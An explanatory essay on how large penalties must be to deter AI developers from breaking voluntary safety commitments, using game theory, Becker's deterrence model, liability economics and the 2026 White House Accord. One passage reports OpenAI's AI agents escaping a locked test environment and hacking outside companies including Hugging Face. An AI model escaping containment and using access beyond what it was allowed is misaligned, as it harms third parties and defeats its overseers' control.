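# Penalties for breaking voluntary AI safety commitments: how strong they must be to deter the first defector

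## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and how one gets broken

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do something, or not do something, for safety when no law requires it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made such promises to governments, the public and each other since at least 2023. Many are promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to let outsiders test it. Others concern timing, such as a promise to keep a model off the market until certain safeguards exist, or to accept pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it.

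Promises about timing are hard to keep because a developer that waits can permanently lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose six developers agree not to release any model capable of carrying out cyberattacks on its own until outside evaluators have tested its safeguards for six months. Three months in, one developer has a finished model that its own engineers think is safe enough. If it releases now while the other five wait, it would have the market to itself for three months and could spend the income on chips for its next model. The other five or a government might then penalize it. If it expects to lose less from any penalty than it gains from the lead, it has a reason to release.

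Each of the six is a signatory, meaning a developer that has joined a shared commitment. A signatory defects if it breaks the commitment while still bound by it. If it openly leaves the agreement before acting, it has withdrawn, and a penalty written for members may no longer apply to it. The first defector is the signatory that breaks the commitment while all the others still keep it. It can therefore gain ground on all of them at once, and it cannot claim that another signatory broke the commitment first.

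### Four ways out of a promise

The developer in this case could release the model and announce it. Others can discover an open breach without an inspector, so it is easy to penalize, provided that somebody has the authority and the will to do so.

It could also sell access to a few customers under confidentiality terms while telling the other five developers that it is still waiting. A developer pays the penalty for a secret breach only if someone finds and proves it. If one in four secret releases is found and proven, the expected penalty is a quarter of the announced one, so a penalty large enough to deter an open breach may not deter a secret one.

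A less dramatic way to break a commitment is to reinterpret its text. The developer might hire a consultancy for a cursory check, call that the outside evaluation, and release the model. Or it might argue that its model falls outside the agreed class because a human has to approve the first step of any attack. No penalty can be applied until someone with recognised authority rules on what the words mean. Raising the penalty does not solve this, and it exposes an honest signatory that read the same vague sentence differently to a heavier punishment by mistake.

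Many commitments sit in policies that a developer writes for itself and may amend. It can change "six months" to "an appropriate period" one day and release a model the next without breaking the policy. If it publishes the change, it has withdrawn from that part of the promise, and a penalty for defection does not apply. Only a rule about amendments would cover this case, such as a long notice period during which the old text still binds.

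### Two games the signatories may be playing

Whether a penalty is necessary depends on what a developer would do if it were sure the others would keep their word. Game theorists study these choices with payoff tables, which list what a player earns under each combination of moves. Two classic games fit the six developers' situation. The numbers below are invented and show what one developer earns, in arbitrary points, before any penalty.

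In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the commitment pays whatever the others do:

| Prisoner's dilemma | The other five keep it | The other five break it |
|---|---|---|
| This developer keeps the commitment | 3 | 0 |
| This developer breaks the commitment | 5 | 2 |

A developer that breaks the commitment earns 5 instead of 3 if the others keep it, and 2 instead of 0 if they break it. The gain from defecting, G, is how much more the first defector earns than it would by complying, which here is 5 − 3 = 2. All six developers face the same payoffs, so without a penalty they all break the commitment and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping it. More trust does not help, because a developer that is certain the others will comply still earns more by defecting.

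The penalty, S, works by lowering the payoff from breaking the commitment. Suppose every breaker receives it. With S = 1, the bottom row becomes 4 and 1, and breaking still has the higher payoff in both columns. With S = 3, it becomes 2 and −1, and keeping has the higher payoff in both. The deterrence condition is that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from defecting. A smaller penalty lowers the defector's payoff but doesn't change its choice.

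The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each can leave and catch a hare alone. Breaking now pays only if the others are likely to break too:

| Stag hunt | The other five keep it | The other five break it |
|---|---|---|
| This developer keeps the commitment | 5 | 0 |
| This developer breaks the commitment | 3 | 2 |

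A developer might face the payoffs in this table if, for instance, an accident with a hastily released model would cost it more than it would earn from three months of extra sales. G is then 3 − 5 = −2, so no developer wants to be the first defector. One may still defect first if it believes that the others are about to defect. Let q be the probability that the other five break the commitment. A developer earns 5(1 − q) on average if it keeps the commitment and 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q if it breaks it, so keeping it is better as long as q is below one half.

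A penalty of S = 1, which was useless in the prisoner's dilemma, makes the agreement considerably sturdier against that suspicion. Breaking now earns 2 − q, and keeping stays the better choice until q reaches three quarters. The penalty also lowers q itself, since each signatory knows that the others face it too. Inspection can have some of the same effect without punishment. If an evaluator reports that the five rivals really are waiting, a developer no longer has a reason to break. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would only learn from the same report, with no penalty behind it, that it could get ahead by breaking.

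The developers' situation is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, the first of the two games. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing development. The signers stated that no single lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Their statement fits both games, because a developer that holds back while everyone else races earns 0 in both tables. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". This also fits both games, because all six developers do better if they all keep the promise than if they all break it. The games differ in whether a developer would race while the others held back, and neither statement is evidence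 about that.

The commercial pressure points towards the prisoner's dilemma. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* observes that the money to be made from a quick release can tempt a company to release a model before fixing problems found in testing. But the six developers may not all face the same payoffs, and none of them can see the others' payoffs. A developer about to fall behind may gain a great deal from an early release, while the market leader gains little. An agreement that has to hold in either game needs a penalty large enough for the prisoner's dilemma, but a larger penalty does more harm when it is mistakenly imposed on a developer that complied.

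### From the 2023 pledges to the deadlines of December 2026

The first prominent shared commitments date from July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have their models tested before release and to share information about risks. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported one more major signature a year later. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is close to the promise of the six developers above, except that each company set its own thresholds in its own policy. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul commitments included a penalty for breaking them.

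Holding models back came under serious consideration in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in early August the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to try to end confusion over the regulation of frontier models (the most capable ones).

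Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. By pacing he meant that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that third parties confirm it, without a halt to training. He thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

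Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each developer gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check whether it honours its commitments and report incidents. This step mainly addresses secret breaches, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. The second step is an agreement among developers in democratic countries on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where possible. Only the second and third steps would bind several developers to a slower pace, and Anthropic did not promise to take either unilaterally.

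On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026). The text describes four layers of safeguards:

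- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

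None of the four layers requires a company to delay a model. The Accord roughly matches Amodei's first step but is weaker, because it calls for an auditor without specifying employee-like access. National Law Review points out that the text sets no qualifications or independence standard for auditors, does not require their reports to be published, and does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

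The Accord's verbs are also weak. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares this language with the agreements that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, negotiates with companies. Those agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" because no conduct could prove such a sentence false. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the Accord's closing lines, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, include the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The Accord therefore does contain a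 commitment, but the wording is so loose that a signatory could reinterpret its way out of most of it.

The document states no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

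The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees more force in the arrangement because the companies made their promises in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against firms that deceive consumers, might therefore be able to punish a company that broke them. That is possible, but the FTC would probably need a definite claim that turned out to be untrue, and commitments worded with "should" contain few of those. The Cato Institute also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether penalties would be only financial or could include keeping products off the market. It also raises the problem of new developers that never signed and so have no commitment to break.

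Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed principles for legislation.

On 3 December the task force and the companies met and agreed on deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The list of participants includes SpaceX in place of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed in September.

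Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which still called the Accord nonbinding but thought the meeting added heft to it. The 31 December deadline gives a yes or no test of whether a company has hired an auditor, which the earlier wording, "should implement", did not. If a company announced an auditor it had not hired, the FTC would have a much clearer case against it. The commitment on the board committee is as loose as before, because companies only "will aim to" meet it. The announced terms include no consequence for missing a date.

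An auditor's fee is a small expense for any of these companies, so the deadlines will hardly test whether a company keeps a promise when it could gain a great deal by breaking it. An agreement to hold back a finished model would test this. Whether the agreement lasted would depend on how large a penalty must be to outweigh the lead from an early release, who could impose the penalty before that lead became permanent, and whether one breach would lead the other signatories to break the commitment too.

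## What a developer gains by breaking a commitment first

The most visible part of G, the gain from defecting, is what the defector sells while its rivals wait. These sales shrink once the rivals release their own models, but other parts of G last longer. A company that has built its software around one model must rewrite and retest that software before moving to another, so some of the new customers will stay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists such switching costs among the advantages of moving first, together with early access to scarce hardware, data and research talent. A visible lead can also attract investors, whose money pays for chips to train the developer's next model.

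Being second has advantages too. A later entrant can build on the leader's research, see what customers buy, and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the first mover's, and they describe their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

In AI, followers can copy a great deal from the leader. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and they buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that the American companies' sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead, but that distillation alone erases about half of that lead. A defector that releases its model to everyone lets this copying start early. If it sells to a few customers in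 secret, rivals have less to copy, but it also earns less.

The gain may also compound, because AI research is mostly software work and a model that codes well can help build its successor. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. Whether a first defector gains from this compounding depends on what the signatories promised. If they only promised to delay release, the five that comply can still use their own finished models in-house, and the defector's only extra help is the chips it buys with its early income. If they promised to slow training or limit the use of AI in research, the defector gets a speedup that the others have given up. A pacing agreement therefore probably creates a larger G than a release delay of the same length.

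### What the defector loses without any penalty

Some costs of breaking the commitment fall on the defector even if nobody punishes it, and these must be subtracted from G. A hastily released model may cause an accident that delays the developer's other work. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. Injured parties may sue, and customers who learn that a product is unsafe pay less for it or leave.

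Askell and colleagues doubt that these costs are large enough. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, and a company that cares only about profit ignores losses beyond its own bankruptcy. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't generally race to cut safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures.

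*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how much accident risk a developer will accept for a lead. Two firms develop a technology, and further development may at any moment trigger a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If its rival isn't developing, a firm compares the percentage by which further development would raise its profits with the probability of disaster. If another month of work raises all future profits by 5% and carries a 2% chance of ending them, the firm continues. If the chance is 6%, it stops. Once the risk outweighs the gain, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too, so G is negative and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The firms' calculation doesn't include harm to anyone else.

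Some developers talk as if G, the gain from defecting first, were already negative for them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Taken literally, this means that he would not want to be the first defector. It is weak evidence, since he gave up nothing by saying it and advocating a pause is easier than keeping a finished model off the market. Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer a pause but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If G were negative for every developer, they would need reassurance about each other more than enforcement, so Amodei presumably expects G to be positive for at least one of them.

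### The six developers in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, each of the six developers earns $3 billion a quarter while all of them comply. A lone defector earns $13 billion in the quarter it defects. If all six race, each earns $1 billion a quarter, because they undercut each other's prices and pay for more accidents.

G is then 13 − 3 = $10 billion, more than the developer ordinarily earns in nine months. The $13 billion includes the present value of customers and staff who stay afterwards. It is net of the losses the defector expects from accidents and lawsuits, but not of any penalty for breaking the commitment.

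### How long leads have lasted, and what they earn

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, through June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

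On these numbers G looks modest. If the extra income arrived evenly over a thirteen-week quarter and a rival overtook the lone defector after seven weeks, G would fall from $10 billion to about $5.4 billion. Some leads were so small that customers may not have noticed them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later.

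But the seven-week median describes leads when every company is racing. If a first defector's rivals keep their promise to wait, its lead lasts at least until the waiting period ends. The median also measures how long each model led, rather than each company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row.

Developers outside the agreement also limit the defector's lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing them. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored slightly lower than Google's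 Gemini 3 Pro had seven months earlier. Once such a model is available, the defector can no longer charge much for the abilities that put it ahead, even if all five signatories are still waiting.

The revenue from a lead is harder to establish, because the public figures are unaudited and mostly come from the press. They are run rates, which project a recent period's sales over a full year. OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

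A developer with annual sales of $65 billion sells about $16 billion a quarter. To gain an extra $10 billion in a quarter, it would have to raise sales by more than 60%, even before covering the cost of serving the new customers. The invented G is therefore of a plausible order of magnitude but probably high for a single quarter's profit. Both companies also grew quickly while the top place kept changing hands, which suggests that a developer can be behind for some weeks without great damage, although growth in the whole market could have hidden the loss.

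### Whether the next lead could be permanent

If AI systems do more and more of the research, a leader may pull ahead faster than the others can copy it. Suppose a defector is three months ahead. Its rivals close 20% of the gap each month by copying, while its better model adds 5% by speeding up its research. The gap then shrinks by 15% a month, to about two weeks after a year. If the faster research adds 25% instead, the gap grows to more than five months after a year and keeps growing. These rates are invented, but they show that a moderate change in how much the better model speeds up research can determine whether a lead fades or becomes permanent.

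The record up to June 2026 fits the first case. Rivals kept catching up even as Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code. This is only partly reassuring, because writing code is only part of research. Epoch AI's index also dates models by their release, so it would not show a lead that a developer kept in-house.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the extreme case of a company with a system more than a decade ahead of existing ones in cyber offence and defence. They noted that the company could use its lead to undermine competitors or seize resources. Market feedback and lawsuits would then come too late to matter. However, they called the argument for a race with a definite finishing line speculative, and thought that AI development might instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

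Even a small chance of a permanent lead can affect a developer's choice. If it sees a 5% chance that defecting will bring a lead worth $1 trillion, this adds $50 billion to G, five times the gain in the invented example. The same developer should also expect more danger to itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between countries to build superintelligence, lets the winner's advantage vary from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything) and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. A 15% chance of losing everything can outweigh a large prize, but only for a player that believes the estimate and already has a lot to lose.

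The evidence suggests that a developer that breaks a promise to delay a release by a few months gains some billions of dollars (G), roughly in proportion to its sales. For a promise to slow down AI-driven research, past leads don't give a reliable upper limit on G.

### How the number of rivals and their skill change the temptation

A developer's gain from cutting safety also depends on whom it is racing against. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at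 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model can be used to find when a first team would start to cut corners, although it contains no commitments. If every team starts at full safety and none knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The team therefore gains from the cut if e/μ is greater than 1/n.

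When μ = 4 and e = 1, a team gains by cutting safety first if 1/n is less than e/μ = 1/4, where n is the number of teams. This holds for six teams but not for two. A team with five rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it risks less by being careless. The other teams then cut safety too, which makes winning worth less, until each team's safety level is s = μ/(en). For six teams this is 4/6, which leaves a one in three chance of disaster.

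The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster in four cases:

| What the teams know | Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | Six teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | Six teams, μ = 4, e = 0.5 | Six teams, μ = 1, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 83% |
| Only their own | 8% | 43% | 6% | 86% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 50% | 31% | 86% |

The last column shows what happens when skill matters less. With μ = 1, the best possible team is only one point better than the worst, and any team can make up the difference by dropping all its precautions. With μ = 4, a weak team gains little from doing so. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against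 more rivals.

In most of these cases, the risk of disaster is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then only has to stay ahead of the second, and it chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a leader 0.3 points ahead chooses s = 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader a full point ahead takes every precaution. This suggests that the incentive to break an agreement is strongest when several developers are almost level, as the leading ones were on Epoch AI's index in June 2026.

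### What rivals should know about each other

The better team always wins in that model, which exaggerates the value of a small lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If the states' performance levels, again capability minus safety, are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

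where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 98% chance when m = 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a large improvement in the odds.

When capabilities are public knowledge, states that find themselves far apart compete less, while states that find themselves close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is the more dangerous condition only if the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, the threshold was m = 6. Their example of close rivals is the space race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed within four months. This one historical case shows the mechanism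 but can't confirm the model.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more favourable view of openness because their two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. In the two earlier models, a team chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before the rival reacts, which makes breaking a pacing arrangement more attractive.

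This suggests that the outside evaluators Amodei proposed should be careful about what they publish. Signatories need to know whether a rival is keeping the agreed limits, but they may not need its detailed test scores, which could show two competitors how close they are.

### When complying is the better choice

Askell and colleagues put the developer's decision into a single inequality. Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. A developer earns a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. It does better by cooperating if

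p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Five changes therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust (higher p), a larger shared benefit (higher a), a smaller loss for a developer that cooperates when others defect (higher b), less to gain from defecting alone (lower c), and a worse outcome if everyone defects (lower d). G is c − a in this notation.

In the invented example, a developer earns $3 billion if all comply (a), $13 billion if it alone breaks the commitment (c), and $1 billion if all race (d). If a developer that complies while the rest race earns less than $1 billion, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust cannot help until c falls or a rises. Joint safety research might raise a somewhat. Liability and regulation lower c, and a penalty for breaking the commitment would too.

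Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be easier in practice than in this one-off choice, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and a developer that cheats today may lose the others' cooperation later. They noted that very rapid progress would weaken this effect. If taking the lead once could decide the race, a developer would have little reason to care whether its rivals cooperated afterwards.

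## How large a fine must be, and how large fines are now

A fine lowers what a developer can expect to earn by defecting alone. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave economists the standard way to work out how large it must be. He assumed that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what the person could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Suppose the offence brings in Y, and with probability p the authorities convict the offender and impose a punishment worth f. The expected utility of the offence is then

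p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who cares only about average earnings, this comes to Y − p·f.

In the invented example of the six developers, a lone defector earns $13 billion in the quarter and a developer that complies earns $3 billion, so the gain from defecting, G, is $10 billion. If a defector has to pay a fine of S billion dollars with probability p, defecting is no better than complying when 13 − p·S ≤ 3, or p·S ≥ 10. The general condition for deterrence is p·S ≥ G. If there is an even chance that somebody finds, proves and punishes the defection (p = 1/2), the fine must be at least $20 billion.

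This assumes the developer pays at once. If it pays two years later and discounts the future at 10% a year, the fine must be 1.1² = 1.21 times as large, or about $24 billion.

Payments of this size are rare but have precedents. In 2015 BP agreed to pay about $20 billion, in instalments over more than a decade, for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed eleven people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A developer that released a model three months early without hurting anyone would probably be asked to pay much less.

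Becker noticed that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing each of them more. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society little beyond its collection, because someone else receives the money. If offenders care only about their average outcome, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the fine deters them just as well. The cheapest policy would then be an enormous fine with a chance of punishment close to zero. For the six developers, the fine would have to be $100 billion if one defection in ten were punished, and $1 trillion if one in a hundred were. This policy fails because no developer could pay $1 trillion, and a mistaken fine could ruin an honest signatory.

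Another reason to spend money on inspection is that the certainty of conviction may deter people more than the severity of the sentence. Judges commonly believe this, and Becker showed that it is true of offenders who like risk. Doubling p deters them more than doubling the fine. A developer that is falling behind might act like such an offender. If it expects to go out of business within a year unless it catches up, a fine of $40 billion may deter it no more than one of $20 billion.

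### When honest signatories pay by mistake

The condition p·S ≥ G leaves out the chance that a signatory pays a fine although it complied. Let e be the false-finding rate, the probability of such a mistake in a given quarter. Complying then earns 3 − e·S and defecting earns 13 − p·S, so the deterrence condition becomes

(p − e)·S ≥ G.

Mistakes weaken deterrence because a developer that may have to pay anyway loses less by defecting.

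They also give it a reason to leave the agreement. Suppose its departure would start a general race in which every developer earns $1 billion a quarter. Staying is then worthwhile if 3 − e·S ≥ 1, or e·S ≤ 2. This participation condition sets an upper limit on the fine, while the deterrence condition sets a lower one. The limits below are calculated from the invented payoffs, with p = 1/2, and do not come from Becker.

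| False-finding rate (e) | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine that signatories accept | Does any fine work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 billion | no limit | yes |
| 2% | $21 billion | $100 billion | yes |
| 5% | $22 billion | $40 billion | yes |
| 10% | $25 billion | $20 billion | no |

The two limits meet when e is one in twelve, or 8.3%, and only a fine of exactly $24 billion would work there. In general, let B be what a developer gains from the agreement compared with a race, here $2 billion a quarter. Some fine satisfies both conditions only if

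e/p ≤ B/(G + B).

In the example the right-hand side is 2/12, so whoever imposes the fine must be at least six times as likely to punish a defector as to punish a signatory that complied. If the process is less accurate than that, any fine large enough to deter defection will also drive honest signatories out.

A stricter standard of proof can therefore make an agreement possible even though it lets more defectors escape. Suppose it lowers e from 10% to 3% and p from 50% to 40%. Any fine between about $27 billion and $67 billion would then work, whereas no fine did before. More thorough inspection or clearer wording could both lower e and raise p.

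The participation condition depends on what happens after a developer leaves. If the other five kept waiting, the leaver would earn the same $13 billion as a lone defector. It would leave even if e were zero, and it would not pay the fine, which applies only to members. A fine can keep developers in the agreement only if the others would stop waiting once one left, or if a law also binds the leaver.

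### Gain, harm, turnover or a fixed sum

An authority could base the fine on what the defector gained. This follows the deterrence condition most directly, but the fine has to be larger than the gain because the defector might escape it. If the fine S and the gain G are both $10 billion and the probability p of having to pay is one half, the defector expects to pay $5 billion and keep $5 billion. The authority has to multiply the gain by 1/p, which makes the fine $20 billion. To calculate the gain, the authority also has to estimate what the defector would have earned by waiting, and the best evidence for that is in the defector's own files.

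Another approach is to set the fine equal to the harm, which is how Becker interpreted the old demand that the punishment fit the crime. A harm-based fine doesn't aim to prevent every breach. Suppose an early release is expected to cost the public $4 billion. With p at one half, a fine of $8 billion makes the developer expect to pay $4 billion, but it gains $10 billion and releases the model anyway. The developer's gain is larger than the harm, but this doesn't justify the release, because much of the $10 billion is business taken from the five developers that kept their promise, and society as a whole gains far less. Harm is also an awkward measure for rare disasters, because most early releases might injure nobody, while the worst could cost more than any company owns.

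Fines based on turnover, a company's total sales, require neither estimate. They also grow with the company, as G roughly does. But they treat different kinds of developer unequally. Alphabet, Google's parent, had sales of about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a fine of 3% would have cost it $10.5 billion. The same percentage would cost a developer with $65 billion in sales less than $2 billion, although it might gain just as much from an early release. A fine based on past sales is also small relative to a fast-growing company. If a developer's sales rise from $20 billion to $70 billion in a year and the fine is 3% of the earlier figure, it pays $600 million, less than 1% of its current sales.

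A fixed maximum is the easiest rule to write and apply, and everyone knows it in advance, but it is also the least connected to G. A developer with annual sales of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### Fines larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when people owe more than they can pay. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because the rest can't be collected. Shavell also gives the larger example of a utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

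In the deterrence condition, S therefore counts only up to the value of the developer's assets, A, so no fine deters unless p·A ≥ G. If G is $10 billion, the developer needs at least $20 billion in collectable assets when p is one half, and $100 billion when p is one tenth. The $100 billion requirement rules out Becker's cheap policy for all but the richest companies. Even a developer with a very high valuation may be unable to pay that much, because its value may consist mostly of investors' hopes for its next models, and a ruinous fine would destroy those hopes. A government that relies on the developer's models might also hesitate to bankrupt it, and the developer would know that.

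Shavell also compared strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any accident it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took less than the proper care. He found that negligence gives injurers enough reason to take proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, because taking that care frees them from liability.

Suppose that waiting three months costs a developer $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 10% to 2%. The developer has $110 billion. Under strict liability, waiting saves it 8% of $110 billion, or $8.8 billion, so it doesn't wait. Under negligence, waiting saves it 10% of $110 billion, or $11 billion, so it waits. For the public, waiting is worth 8% of $500 billion, or $40 billion, under either rule.

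A penalty for breaking a clear commitment resembles the negligence rule, because a signatory that keeps its word owes nothing unless it is fined by mistake. An authority can also punish an early release without waiting for a disaster, so p need not depend on how likely a disaster is. If an inspector catches half of all early releases, the same $110 billion is more than enough to cover a $20 billion fine.

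One remedy is to admit only companies that can pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements can improve decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how carefully to do it. But they may also keep out some companies that ought to take part. A rule that every signatory must have $20 billion available would exclude most young AI companies, which might then race outside the agreement.

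The other remedy he considered is insurance, which strengthens incentives to take care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is, but otherwise weakens them. An insurer with no access to a developer's internal tests would have to charge a careless developer the same premium as a careful one. Developers also might not buy the cover voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses that the injurer would never have had to pay.

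### What the law punishes, and how heavily

As of December 2026, the largest fine available under a law written for advanced AI is in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, allows the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $65 billion, the maximum is $1.95 billion.

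The fine applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested. Breaking a promise to rival developers is not itself grounds for a fine, so an early release would lead to one only if it also broke one of the Act's rules, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

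When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account voluntary commitments in a code of practice and any that the provider has made under Article 93(3), which lets the Commission turn a provider's offer to reduce a serious risk into a binding obligation. A promise to wait could therefore become enforceable, but only if the developer first offered it to the Commission during an inquiry into its model.

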